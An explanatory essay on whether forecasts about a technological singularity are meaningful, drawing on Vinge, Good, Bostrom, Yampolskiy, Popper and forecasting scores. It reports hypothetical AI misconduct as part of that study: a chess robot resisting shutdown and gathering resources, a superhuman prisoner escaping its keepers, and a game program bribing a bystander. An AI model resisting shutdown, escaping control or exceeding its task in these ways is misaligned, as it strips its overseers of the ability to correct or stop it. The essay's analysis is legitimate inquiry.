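# Whether the unpredictability of a technological singularity makes forecasts of its effects meaningless or merely uncertain

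## What is a technological singularity supposed to make unpredictable?

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which greater-than-human intelligence causes changes that present models cannot predict. "Models" here covers anything people use to anticipate events, from economists' growth equations to a novelist's sense of the next century. Most writers expect the intelligence to be a machine's, though some also allow for networks of people and computers, or for humans with improved brains. The idea took shape among mathematicians in the 1950s and 1960s, spread through science fiction, and now has a literature in philosophy and computer science. Much of that literature concerns whether the singularity will happen, but a separate dispute concerns what anyone can usefully say about its aftermath. Some people conclude that statements about the aftermath are empty, while others consider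 them ordinary forecasts with unusually wide error. They often mean different things by "singularity", partly because of the word's history.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" comes from *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memorial article by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) about his friend, a founder of modern computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

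That one sentence is the only record of the remark, and it is thin evidence of von Neumann's views because Ulam was paraphrasing him. In a letter to Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described the draft as "written in haste", though there was still time to change it. The preceding sentence concerns von Neumann's worry that people might one day stop caring about science. The remark does not mention machines smarter than people or prediction. It is about how much would change, and a person could know in some detail that familiar life was about to end.

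In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good argued that the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

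Good wavered over how much he could say about what would follow the explosion. He would not guess at the principles on which later machines would work, and he expected society to be transformed "in an unimaginable way". But he also took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a million times that, a "megakeynes". He added that "the sign is uncertain", since the machine might let humanity survive indefinitely or might make it redundant. Good therefore had a view about the size of the effect, even though he doubted its direction.

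Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), he treated superhuman intelligence as the essence of the event, and he thought von Neumann had only normal progress in mind. His case for sudden change rests on how quickly solutions to a problem can be tried out. Natural selection tries them out in the world, over generations. People run "what if's" in their heads, thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals, and Vinge expected such machines between 2005 and 2030. He called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

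Vinge's often-repeated phrase "an opaque wall across the future" originally described a problem for writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to get the technology right. They had once been able to set their most fantastic civilisations millions of years ahead, but Vinge reported that their careful extrapolations now ran into the unknowable much sooner. He did not mean the wall literally, since the same essay discusses what might lie beyond it. He argued that people could not confine a superhuman machine and that human extinction was one possible result. He also thought that the "best guesses" about the aftermath would come from thinking about "strong superhumanity", a mind better in kind and not only faster. To illustrate the difference, he doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would arrive at any human insight.

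### The borrowed image

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or not well-behaved. A simple example is 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero and has no value at zero. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, the equations give an infinite density at the centre of a black hole. Most physicists take this as a sign that the theory fails there, not that the density is actually infinite.

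In a 1998 reply to critics, Vinge wrote that by "singularity" he meant a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description has to take over. He did not claim that anything becomes infinite, and he agreed that the name's greatest weakness was that it suggests something does.

On this reading, the metaphor gives less support than it seems to for the claim that we can know nothing about what follows a singularity. The formula 1/x fails only at x = 0 and works on both sides of it. The failure is also in the description, and somebody may find a better one.

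Ulam's phrase was "essential singularity", which in complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers, is the most severe kind. The function e^(1/z) has one at zero. In any region around zero, however small, it takes every value except zero infinitely often, so knowing that z is close to zero barely narrows down the function's value. Ulam probably had this technical meaning at least partly in mind, though he may have meant "essential" in its everyday sense. On the next page he described von Neumann's way of extrapolating from history as "a sort of analytic continuation", the procedure for extending a function beyond the region where its values are known. That procedure breaks down at a singularity. Ulam also recorded that most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War came true, but that the calamity he thought extremely likely soon after it did not happen.

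Popular accounts often replace the singularity with a black hole's event horizon, the boundary from inside which no signal returns. steven0461 (2012), in *Event Horizon Thesis*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, used the horizon to explain why we could not see past the arrival of smarter minds. Replacing the singularity with a horizon changes the meaning, because general relativity fails at a singularity but still describes quite well what happens to a traveller who crosses a horizon. The traveller cannot report back, but the theory can partly make up for the missing observations.

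### Several claims under one word

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to define the concept more precisely. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) complained that conversations about it ranged so widely that they rarely stayed on any one part long enough to test it. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. Good was invited but did not comment. An open debate followed for two weeks that September on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group with high hopes of remaking humanity through technology. Eight of the comments appeared again in an anthology chapter by Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013), *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*.

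The most useful of them for the question of prediction came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who identified three claims in the word "singularity". "Verticality" is the claim that change becomes extremely fast, "superintelligence" that a system will far exceed the best human minds at nearly all intellectual tasks, and "unpredictability" that nobody can foresee the world that follows.

These need not occur together. In Bostrom's example, advanced nanotechnology could make progress very fast by today's standards without any superintelligence. Change could also be abrupt and superintelligence real even if Unpredictability turned out to be false. Bostrom thought it a purely verbal question whether that would mean no singularity had occurred, or that one had occurred and Vinge had been wrong about its nature. He also thought it unfortunate that people had built unpredictability into the definition,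 because it tended to create "a mental block". He was reasonably confident of some things about the world after a singularity, for instance that a superintelligence would spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

Damien Broderick, an Australian writer with a book on the subject, relayed a different classification by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who distinguished three ideas of the singularity. In the Transcension, people turn into something completely different and unknowable. The Inflexion Point is the moment when growth on the S-shaped curve of progress begins to slow. The Wall, or Prediction Horizon, is the date after which events become too strange for us to predict or understand. Vinge replied that the Wall was part of what he had meant. The Inflexion Point involves no unpredictability. Broderick attributed the resemblance between the Transcension and the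 Wall to our ignorance, since a future we cannot predict need not be one in which anybody rewrites the laws of physics. Sandberg thought the Transcension was the most dangerous of the three ideas because it left people feeling helpless, and because too many discussions of it ended with the claim that nobody can predict anything, much as a believer might appeal to the will of God.

Nine years later, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky divided people who discuss the singularity into three schools, each with a moderate core claim and a strong one.

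| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive |
| Event horizon | Smarter-than-human minds will make the future different in kind | Predicting a smarter mind takes a mind at least as smart, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable |
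| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can design still smarter minds, in a loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and the loop runs rapidly to superintelligence |

Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might predict what 2099 will be like by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Making any such prediction contradicts the strong event-horizon claim. It also contradicts the strong intelligence-explosion claim, which implies that progress would by then be much faster than Moore's law. The term "the singularity" is therefore used both by people who predict dates and by people who deny that anyone can know what comes after it.

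Some philosophers now define the singularity without mentioning unpredictability. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, uses the term to mean the intelligence explosion. Thorstad (2024), a critic of the hypothesis, describes a break in history after which humanity's fate depends mostly on its interactions with artificial agents. This description includes a prediction about what will shape humanity's fate, and it sets no limit on what can be predicted.

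### How strong is the claim?

Some versions of the claim that a technological singularity is unpredictable are much stronger than others. In one version, the aftermath is unknowable in principle, so no amount of evidence or thought could reveal anything about it. Bostrom read the claim in roughly this way, taking it to mean not only that we know little about the world after the singularity, but that such knowledge is impossible.

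The aftermath might also be unknowable to us now because people today lack the concepts, evidence or intelligence to predict it. The event-horizon school's argument supports only this kind of unpredictability, although the school describes it as absolute. Yudkowsky illustrated the argument with IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue: a person would have to play as well as Deep Blue to know where it would move. An equal of Deep Blue could therefore know, so the limit lies in the predictor's ability rather than in the future itself. Alexander Chislenko, another of Hanson's thirteen, preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because a horizon implies an observer, and different observers reach it at different times.

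The mildest version is that the aftermath will be harder to understand than past change. Forecasters did badly with earlier technologies, and on this view they will do worse with superintelligence. That is a reason for wider error margins and lower confidence. Their forecasts would still mean something, which they would not if the aftermath were unknowable in principle.

In reply to his critics, Vinge defended a mild version of his concept, which he reduced to two points. Superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He still found that very credible. He kept the stronger claim, that superhumans would be unknowable, as an intuition. Hanson had attacked his comparison of people facing posthumans to goldfish facing people, and Vinge admitted that he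 had no "killer argument" in reply. He added that over the previous five or ten years he had found it more and more plausible that a superhuman could be of a tamer kind, with a conscious part no deeper than a person's but extraordinarily good intuition.

Vinge also attached a short piece from 1996 in which he called the posthuman world, in a sense, unknowable to humans, and then described it. Billions of linked minds would merge and divide, and the losers of a competition would remain participants. He introduced the piece as one "possible flavor of unknowability" and added "sic" after the phrase himself.

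The inventor Ray Kurzweil disagrees. He grants that it is hard to see past the singularity's event horizon, but holds that people can think abstractly enough to make meaningful statements about life beyond it, just as physicists reason about the inside of black holes without having been there. He and Vinge may be closer than their reputations suggest. A commenter on the *FAI FAQ draft*, a forum discussion of how to define the singularity, noted that Kurzweil also raises problems of prediction much like Vinge's in his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Part of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as understanding. Bostrom pointed out that people might usefully predict much of what posthumans do while having no idea what it is like to be one.

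A credence here is a person's degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A forecast is a statement about the future that rules something out, has a stated confidence, and can be checked later. Good made a forecast when he called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which implies a credence above 0.5. He also said that the machine would transform society unimaginably, but this is not a forecast, because he gave no confidence for it and no way to tell an unimaginable change from a merely large one.

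People draw two opposite practical conclusions from the supposed unpredictability. Some take it as a reason not to be afraid, because if nobody can know what follows, nobody can know that it will be bad. Others take it as a reason to prepare early, because there may be no chance to learn from events and correct course afterwards. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* argues for urgency on similar grounds. It argues that we can expect superintelligent beings to have ideas we cannot now conceive, so we can expect profound change without knowing its content. By the time such beings exist, it adds, matters will probably be out of human control.

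Bostrom thought that urgency was hard to reconcile with unknowability in principle, because people who cannot anticipate how their actions will affect the world after the singularity have no reason to try to steer towards a good one. Vinge favoured looking ahead, despite his intuition. He thought that if the change came gradually, in a "soft take-off", speculating about what superhumans might be like would be "a matter of life and death".

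## Can we predict anything about minds more capable than our own?

Thinking ahead about superhuman minds is worthwhile only if some guesses about them can do better than chance. People have argued that none can, based on an analogy with animals, a short logical proof, and the philosopher Karl Popper's point about discovery in general. Each argument rules out some kinds of prediction, but none shows that superhuman minds are completely unknowable.

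### Goldfish and insects

Vinge stated his claim of unpredictability most strongly in a magazine interview, *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 1995). He said that once machines are smarter than any human, "things are completely unknowable beyond that point", and that the closest comparison was the rise of humans within the animal kingdom. In a 2008 conversation, which Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024) after Vinge's death, Vinge gave his recurring example of a goldfish, which he said could not understand what the two men were doing that afternoon.

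The analogy assumes that a creature cannot understand any creature much more intelligent than itself. Hanson disputed this in the debate he organised in 1998. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem unable to think abstractly at all, and that the size of the gap has little to do with it. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish general systems, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results, from far more restricted ones. Language made humans general systems, and a general mind can grasp the general nature of another mind if it knows enough about minds. Hanson allowed that the most competitive new minds might require concepts nobody has yet, but he saw little reason to think that nobody could explain those concepts to us or that we could not work them out. He pointed to how much people had learned about quantum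 computers after only a few years of taking them seriously. The physicist David Deutsch takes a similar view of human understanding and is optimistic because of it.

This is convincing against the claim that we could never understand such minds, but it is a weaker defence of forecasting, because an explanation that arrives with the event comes too late to help anyone foresee it. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives the example of people in the 11th century trying to cool their house. They would have seen the point of running river water over nearby surfaces. They had brains like ours and could think abstractly, but they would not have recognised an unexplained sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they did not know the physics that makes it work.

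Vinge had no decisive answer to Hanson, but their views moved closer. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (1998) wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally. Hanson still disagreed about speed. He argued that most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants' world a billion years from now may be very hard to imagine, whereas Vinge expected a change of that order within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

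By 2008 Vinge also thought the question might be moot, since people might become smarter themselves along the way. He recalled the roboticist Hans Moravec telling him in 1982, "I intend to ride that curve". Enhancement might well help people follow events as they happen, provided the change takes years, but it doesn't help anyone making a forecast today with an ordinary brain.

Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the mailing-list debate, used a comparison with insects to argue the other way. An insect probably understands nothing in our sense of the word, but its instincts amount to a working model of its surroundings, and Finney thought that model predicted human beings reasonably well at the level of detail it deals in. Butterflies keep away from large animals, and some of the people who approach a butterfly do want to catch it. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have long thrived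 alongside people. In the same way, we might draw some simple, correct conclusions about how superhuman minds behave without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

However, Finney mostly picked insects that have done well. Butterflies evolved to avoid large animals over a very long period of contact with them. That instinct doesn't help against an insecticide or a plough, which may matter more to a butterfly than a child with a net. Vinge made a related point to Orban, that even Stone Age hunters must have seemed preternaturally fast to other animals, because people could invent a new way of hunting far sooner than natural selection could produce a defence. Finney's argument therefore gives some support to predictions about how superhuman minds would resemble things we have already dealt with, but little to other predictions about them.

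### A proof that nobody can predict every decision

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned the intuition into a proof. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, set out to show that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. He argued by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
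2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. Someone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

In the first step, a person counts as equally smart only if they match the system on all its decisions, or at least on all the hard ones. The contradiction therefore shows only that nobody can predict every decision. Anyone who tries will get some wrong, but the proof still allows a person to predict nine in ten correctly. We already know that a superintelligence would work out seven times eight as 56, although we cannot be sure that it would tell us so.

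The third step is also doubtful. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* contains a version of the same argument about chess. A reader commented that someone could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program with pencil and paper, though the reader admitted that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. Doing so would not make that person a strong chess player in the usual sense, so a person can match a machine's decisions without matching its intelligence. The entry also restricts the principle to domains too complicated for perfect play. In noughts and crosses, for example, a superintelligence could only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies.

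Yampolskiy claims less than his title suggests. He grants that statistical prediction can still beat guesswork, and that people may be able to predict an overall outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. He also cites Rice's theorem, which shows that no single procedure can examine every possible program and decide whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, though people can still prove things about a particular program, especially one they wrote with the proof in mind. Another idea he cites is Stephen Wolfram's computational irreducibility, which holds that the only way to find out what some processes do is to run them. However, the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, whom Yampolskiy quotes, found irreducible processes whose large-scale behaviour is predictable if one ignores the fine detail. Yampolskiy concludes that people can never make AI completely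 safe but can make it safer, because they can predict some things about the systems they design.

### Discoveries nobody has made yet

Nobody in the 11th century could foresee the air conditioner because nobody had yet discovered the principles behind it. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper used this kind of ignorance to argue against the idea that history follows laws that permit long-range prophecy. He argued that we cannot predict the course of history because it depends strongly on the growth of knowledge, which we cannot predict by scientific methods. Anyone who knew today what we will discover only tomorrow would already have discovered it. Popper thought this limit applied to any scientific predictor, human or machine, that tried to predict its own future results. If he was right, a superintelligence could not foresee its own discoveries either.

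Popper's argument rules out knowing in advance the content of future discoveries, or anything that depends on that content. This seriously restricts forecasts of what follows a singularity, because in most accounts machines would make discoveries very quickly. The more they discover, the more of the future depends on things nobody knows now. But the argument applies to all of history, so a singularity would worsen an existing problem. Someone in 1850 thinking about 1950 faced the same limit and could still have predicted a few things sensibly.

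Popper thought that his argument still allowed some kinds of social prediction. Economists, for example, could test a theory by predicting what will happen under stated conditions. People can also predict an achievement without knowing how it will come about. Leonardo da Vinci guessed that people could fly, because birds do, and he was right, although people did not come to fly with the flapping wings he drew. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it in 2012. In between, nobody knew that the particle existed, but a physicist could reasonably have thought it very likely. Popper's argument allows people to assign probabilities to future discoveries, provided that somebody has already thought of them.

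### Sure of the result, unsure of the moves

Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a more capable agent will do but confident of the result it will reach. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with Deep Blue. Its programmers could not name its moves in advance, but they knew it would try to win and could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves.

Chess ratings put a number on this. In the system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised, a player whose rating is D points above the opponent's has an expected score of

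1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. If the players are equal, D is 0 and the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. A gap of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. A gap of 800 gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99, so the stronger player should take about 99 points from 100 games, for instance by winning 98 and drawing two.

That calculation does not involve predicting any moves. The weaker player may guess some moves correctly, such as an obvious recapture, but cannot do so reliably. If each guess had an independent 50% chance of being right, the chance of guessing 40 moves in a row would be 0.5^40, or about one in a trillion. Yampolskiy proposes, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows with the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. That is plausible for moves, but results become less surprising as the difference grows,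 since an expected score of 0.99 leaves much less room for surprise than one of 0.5.

A thought experiment in the same Arbital entry shows how predicting a chess program's moves differs from predicting the result of the game. On each turn, you assign a probability to every move Deep Blue could legally make. You can be perfectly calibrated, meaning that your probabilities match how often the moves are played, without understanding chess. If there are 20 legal moves, you give each one 5%, and Deep Blue plays exactly one of the 20. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. You have the same beliefs about each program's next move, but you would much rather play RandomBlue because you would have a better chance of winning.

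Surprising moves by the two programs also call for opposite reactions. When Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found a better move than you could, and your position is worse than you believed. A surprising move by RandomBlue is probably just a bad move chosen at random. You know that Deep Blue picks moves for their tendency to win, and a list of probabilities for single moves doesn't contain that information.

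Vinge reasoned this way in the essay that made the "opaque wall" famous. In *Technological Singularity*, a slightly changed version of that essay, Vinge (1993) asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He had little doubt that a prisoner would find a way out within some years of the prisoner's own time, and he did not need to know the method to predict this.

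Chess makes prediction look easier than it is likely to be elsewhere, because its rules and goal are known. Chess ratings are also based on games that people and programs have already played, and there is no comparable record of a superintelligence's dealings with humanity. Outside the game, the options are unlimited. Arbital describes a noughts-and-crosses program that turns its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face. The example is absurd, but it shows that the safe prediction of a draw assumed the machine would stay inside the game.

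Greater ability makes agents more likely to get what they want, so forecasting the outcome requires, above all, some idea of what they want. For example, if a grandmaster is playing a small child and wants the child to win, anyone who bets on the grandmaster because of the enormous rating gap will lose their money.

### What forecasters can hold on to

Some predictions require little knowledge of an agent's aims. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, called it ridiculous to claim that nobody can make useful predictions about a world with dominant AI, and suggested starting with what the laws of physics exclude. For example, even an arbitrarily smart agent should be unable to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Vinge had once suggested that any goal people could state and objectively measure might be attainable after the singularity, but he agreed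 that Nielsen had found clear goals that would not be.

Such predictions are only as reliable as present physics. People in the 10th century could not have anticipated the 20th, and we may not have the true laws of nature either. Even if we do, those laws leave a great deal open, including what people want to know about. They seem to forbid travel faster than light, but they permit both human extinction and very long human lives.

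Competition could also make superhuman agents predictable. Where many independent agents compete for the same resources, the wasteful ones lose ground, and the survivors will behave roughly as though they were economising, whatever they are thinking. In 1998 Bostrom thought that economic rationality would predict some behaviour under such competition, though he suspected that there might not be many independent agents. Hanson had already offered a paper that used mathematics to predict behaviour after the singularity from first principles. Clemmensen (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, enjoyed it but objected that it started from "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about the structure and motives of the superintelligence. The objection is fair, since the predictions depend on those assumptions. But ordinary economic forecasts are conditional too, and a conditional prediction is still useful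 to someone who can find out whether the condition holds.

The most influential idea is that some subgoals would be useful for almost any aim. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a robot built only to play good chess would have a reason to resist people who tried to switch it off, because it can't win games while it is off. It would also have reasons to acquire resources, improve itself, and protect its goal from change, since a successor with a different goal would play less chess. Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and called it instrumental convergence. He argued that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek survival, stable goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Observers can also infer a subgoal from what an agent builds, without knowing its final goal. In an example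 from Arbital, people who found a huge alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that its builders wanted to move electricity efficiently, even if they didn't know what the electricity was for.

This argument reduces the need to know an agent's aims but does not remove it. It applies to agents that pursue goals over time in an open world. A system that answers one question and then stops has little use for survival or resources. An agent might also have a final goal that excludes one of the subgoals, such as never using more electricity than its owner allows. Bostrom warned that convergent subgoals would not make behaviour easy to predict, because a superintelligence could pursue them by means that do not occur to us. We can predict from the subgoals alone that an agent will tend to acquire resources, but not which resources, or how much people would lose. Yampolskiy makes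 a stronger prediction in *Unpredictability of AI*, where he holds that all such subgoals reduce to a single drive to become as intelligent as possible.

Another approach, which Bostrom sketched in his 1998 comment on Vinge, is to predict the aims themselves. He reasoned that people will create the first superintelligences, or become them, so they should be able to influence what those minds value. The superintelligences could then use their advanced technology to make the world conform to their values. To predict the distant future, we would therefore ask which values the most influential people are likely to hold when they build the first superintelligence. Each plausible value defines an "attractor", a state of the world with as much as possible of what that value favours. Bostrom expected the future to settle into one of a fairly small number of these states as superintelligences gradually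 rearranged the matter in all the space they had colonised. He called this the track hypothesis because events, once on a given track, would run to its end.

Bostrom himself pointed out some of the gaps. Even if we knew that pleasure would be the dominant value, we might not be able to work out which physical structures contain the most of it. He also assumed that the builders would make no serious mistake. A superintelligence could in principle want to turn the universe into park benches, but he found it hard to imagine why anyone would choose to build one with that goal.

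That assumption looks weaker now than it did in 1998, because developers build modern AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers until the system performs well enough, not by writing values into it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that systems made this way will end up with preferences nobody intended. In a sympathetic review, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk reports that they compare these preferences to the human taste for ice cream. Aliens studying our ancestors millions of years ago would have found it extremely hard to predict that people would one day prefer ice cream to every food then available. Quirk mostly accepts the comparison, but doubts that the book proves an AI would be creative enough to invent such new options. If the comparison holds, we can't predict which track the future will take just from knowing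 what the builders value.

### Endpoints and paths

Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI's preferences would be hard to predict, but that some of its effects can still be predicted. They divide predictions into "hard calls" and "easy calls", and think the forecaster's job is to find the easy ones. Nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after it is dropped into hot water, but the cube will certainly have melted. Nobody knows which lottery numbers will come up, but your ticket will almost certainly lose. They consider it a hard call how a superintelligence would defeat humanity, but an easy call that it could do so and that it would leave no survivors.

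The distinction is sound. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, yet the chance that it lasts an hour is 0.5^60, less than one in a billion billion. The distinction also explains how the book can include a detailed story of extinction that Yudkowsky and Soares say, in *Resources for Part II*, "isn't a prediction". A story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the steps before it, has only about an 11% chance of happening as told, but the same ending might come about in some other way.

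In each of these examples, though, there is a known reason why almost every possibility leads to the same outcome. For the atom and the ice cube, the reason is well-tested physics, and for the lottery it is the number of possible tickets. For extinction, the reason has to be an argument that a superintelligence will have aims of its own, that it could achieve nearly any such aim better by using the Earth for something else, and that people could not stop it. Our ignorance of the aims helps this argument, just as our ignorance of the winning numbers helps the prediction that a ticket will lose. But a lottery is designed to make every number equally likely, whereas AI developers select systems for behaving as people want, and nobody knows how far that selection shifts the odds.

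Quirk searched the book for the phrase "easy call" and found a very mixed collection, including the predictions that the chess program Stockfish will beat you and that superintelligence will not dutifully serve the people who created it. One easy call on the list failed, since anybody in 1972 would have predicted that Vesna Vulović would die when her plane crashed, but she lived. Quirk agrees that artificial minds will greatly exceed human ones and that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but is less persuaded that it would certainly decide to. The chess calculation supports this distinction, because a rating gap is evidence about who would win a contest but not about whether one will happen.

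Other critics are harsher. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, write that the book's title leads readers to expect extensive evidence that everyone will die, and that the book does not provide it. They run an AI company and say their critics accuse them of working to destroy the world, so they are hardly neutral, but that does not affect whether their complaint is correct. Sceptics also find the chess comparison underspecified. It assumes that all people are on one side and all AI systems on the other, that one side's gain is the other's loss, and that the AI wants to win. It also does not define winning, which could mean that the AI owns more than people do or that no people are left.

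A further objection is that someone who can predict an endpoint can usually predict something along the way. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can also say where it will be next month. Climate scientists who make projections for 2100 also make them for 2040 and 2070, though they cannot predict next month's weather. There are exceptions. Leonardo was right about flight but could not have given a date or a working prototype, and a dangerous AI might follow soon after harmless ones that gave no warning. Still, people who believe that training gives AI systems unintended aims should be able to describe signs of those aims that others can look for in systems well short of superintelligence.

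## What makes a statement about the future a forecast and not speculation?

People must be able to check a forecast later. Speculation is a statement about what might happen that gives no level of confidence, or that no later evidence could support or weaken. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu criticized the case for human extinction as "unfalsifiable", meaning that nobody can test it. An untestable prediction can still be meaningful and even true, but it is not a forecast.

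Arguments about the singularity often confuse four properties of a statement about the future. The statement has meaning if people can understand what would have to happen for it to be true. It rules something out if some possible course of events would make it false. It is checkable in time if somebody can find out whether it is true soon enough to use the answer. Its source has known calibration if we know how closely the probabilities that person gave in the past matched how often the predicted events happened.

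The claim that the last human being will die on a Tuesday is easy to understand and rules out the other six days. One in seven is even a sensible probability for it. But no human will be alive to check it, and a good record of forecasting elections would not make anyone better at guessing the day.

### Meaning without testing

The idea that a statement about the world is meaningless unless some possible observation could verify it comes from the logical positivists, a movement that grew out of a circle of philosophers and scientists in 1920s Vienna. They wanted to explain why disputes in metaphysics went on for centuries while scientific disputes ended. If no experience could ever favour one metaphysician over another, they suspected that the two were not really disagreeing about anything.

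Statements about the aftermath of a singularity can be meaningful even by this strict standard. A. J. Ayer, who brought positivism to English readers in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), required only that a statement be verifiable in principle. His example was the claim that there are mountains on the far side of the Moon. Nobody could go and look in 1936, but people knew what they would have to observe, and a Soviet probe photographed the far side in 1959. Likewise, we can't now observe whether people will be alive a century after the first superintelligence, but anyone living then could.

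Most philosophers have since given up the verification principle. It seems to fail its own test, because no observation could verify it. It also has trouble with scientific laws, since no finite number of observations can prove that something always happens.

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, Popper pointed out that a single counterexample can refute a law that no number of observations could prove. He therefore proposed falsifiability as the mark of a scientific theory, but he denied that everything outside science was nonsense. Atomism, for example, was a philosophical speculation for some two thousand years before anyone could test it, yet it was meaningful all that time and its central claim turned out to be right.

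By Popper's criterion, the undated prediction "Somebody will one day build a superintelligence" is not falsifiable, because however many years pass without one, somebody could still build one later, whereas "Nobody will ever build a superintelligence" is falsifiable, because one machine would refute it. Since each statement is the negation of the other, being unfalsifiable can't make a statement false.

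Adding a date to a prediction lets readers check it. Vinge gave the years 2005 to 2030 for superhuman intelligence because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making thirty-year predictions for thirty years. A reader in 2031 will be able to tell whether Vinge was wrong. He wrote that he would be "surprised" by a date outside the range, which suggests high confidence but doesn't give a probability.

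If somebody predicts that AI will kill everyone by 2100, people alive in 2101 can refute the prediction, but nobody can ever confirm it. Anyone who looks back over a list of extinction predictions will therefore find only failures, however large the risk really was.

Precise wording helps a great deal, because it lets people check a statement against what happened. In a review of long-range forecasting, the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy) quotes a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was a few per cent too high. Many old forecasts are too vague to check this way. Coefficient Giving also warns that the information needed to judge even a precise forecast may no longer exist when the time comes. This is a particular danger for forecasts about a singularity, because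 statistics on output and employment depend on institutions that might not survive it.

### Scoring a probability

A probability rules out outcomes only weakly. If Maria gives an event an 80% chance and it doesn't happen, that doesn't refute her forecast, because she allowed a 20% chance of it. But her forecasts can still score well or badly.

The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened, where an event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose that Maria makes ten forecasts at 80% and eight come true. The gap is 0.2 for each of the eight and 0.8 for each of the other two, so her score is

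(8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 = (0.32 + 1.28) / 10 = 0.16.

Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, because the gap is 0.5 whatever happens. If only five of Maria's ten events had happened, she would have scored 0.34, worse than if she had said 50% every time.

Maria gave all ten events an 80% chance and eight happened, so she is perfectly calibrated. But because she gave every event the same probability, she showed no discrimination, which is the ability to tell the events that will happen from those that won't. Suppose Tom gave 90% to the eight that happened and 10% to the two that didn't. His calibration is slightly worse than Maria's, since everything he put at 90% happened, but his Brier score is 0.01, compared with her 0.16. The Brier score is the sum of a term for poor calibration and a term for poor discrimination. These terms are 0 and 0.16 for Maria, and 0.01 and 0 for Tom.

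Forecasters also get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. If Maria thinks an event is 80% likely but says 100% to sound decisive, her expected score worsens from 0.16 to 0.20.

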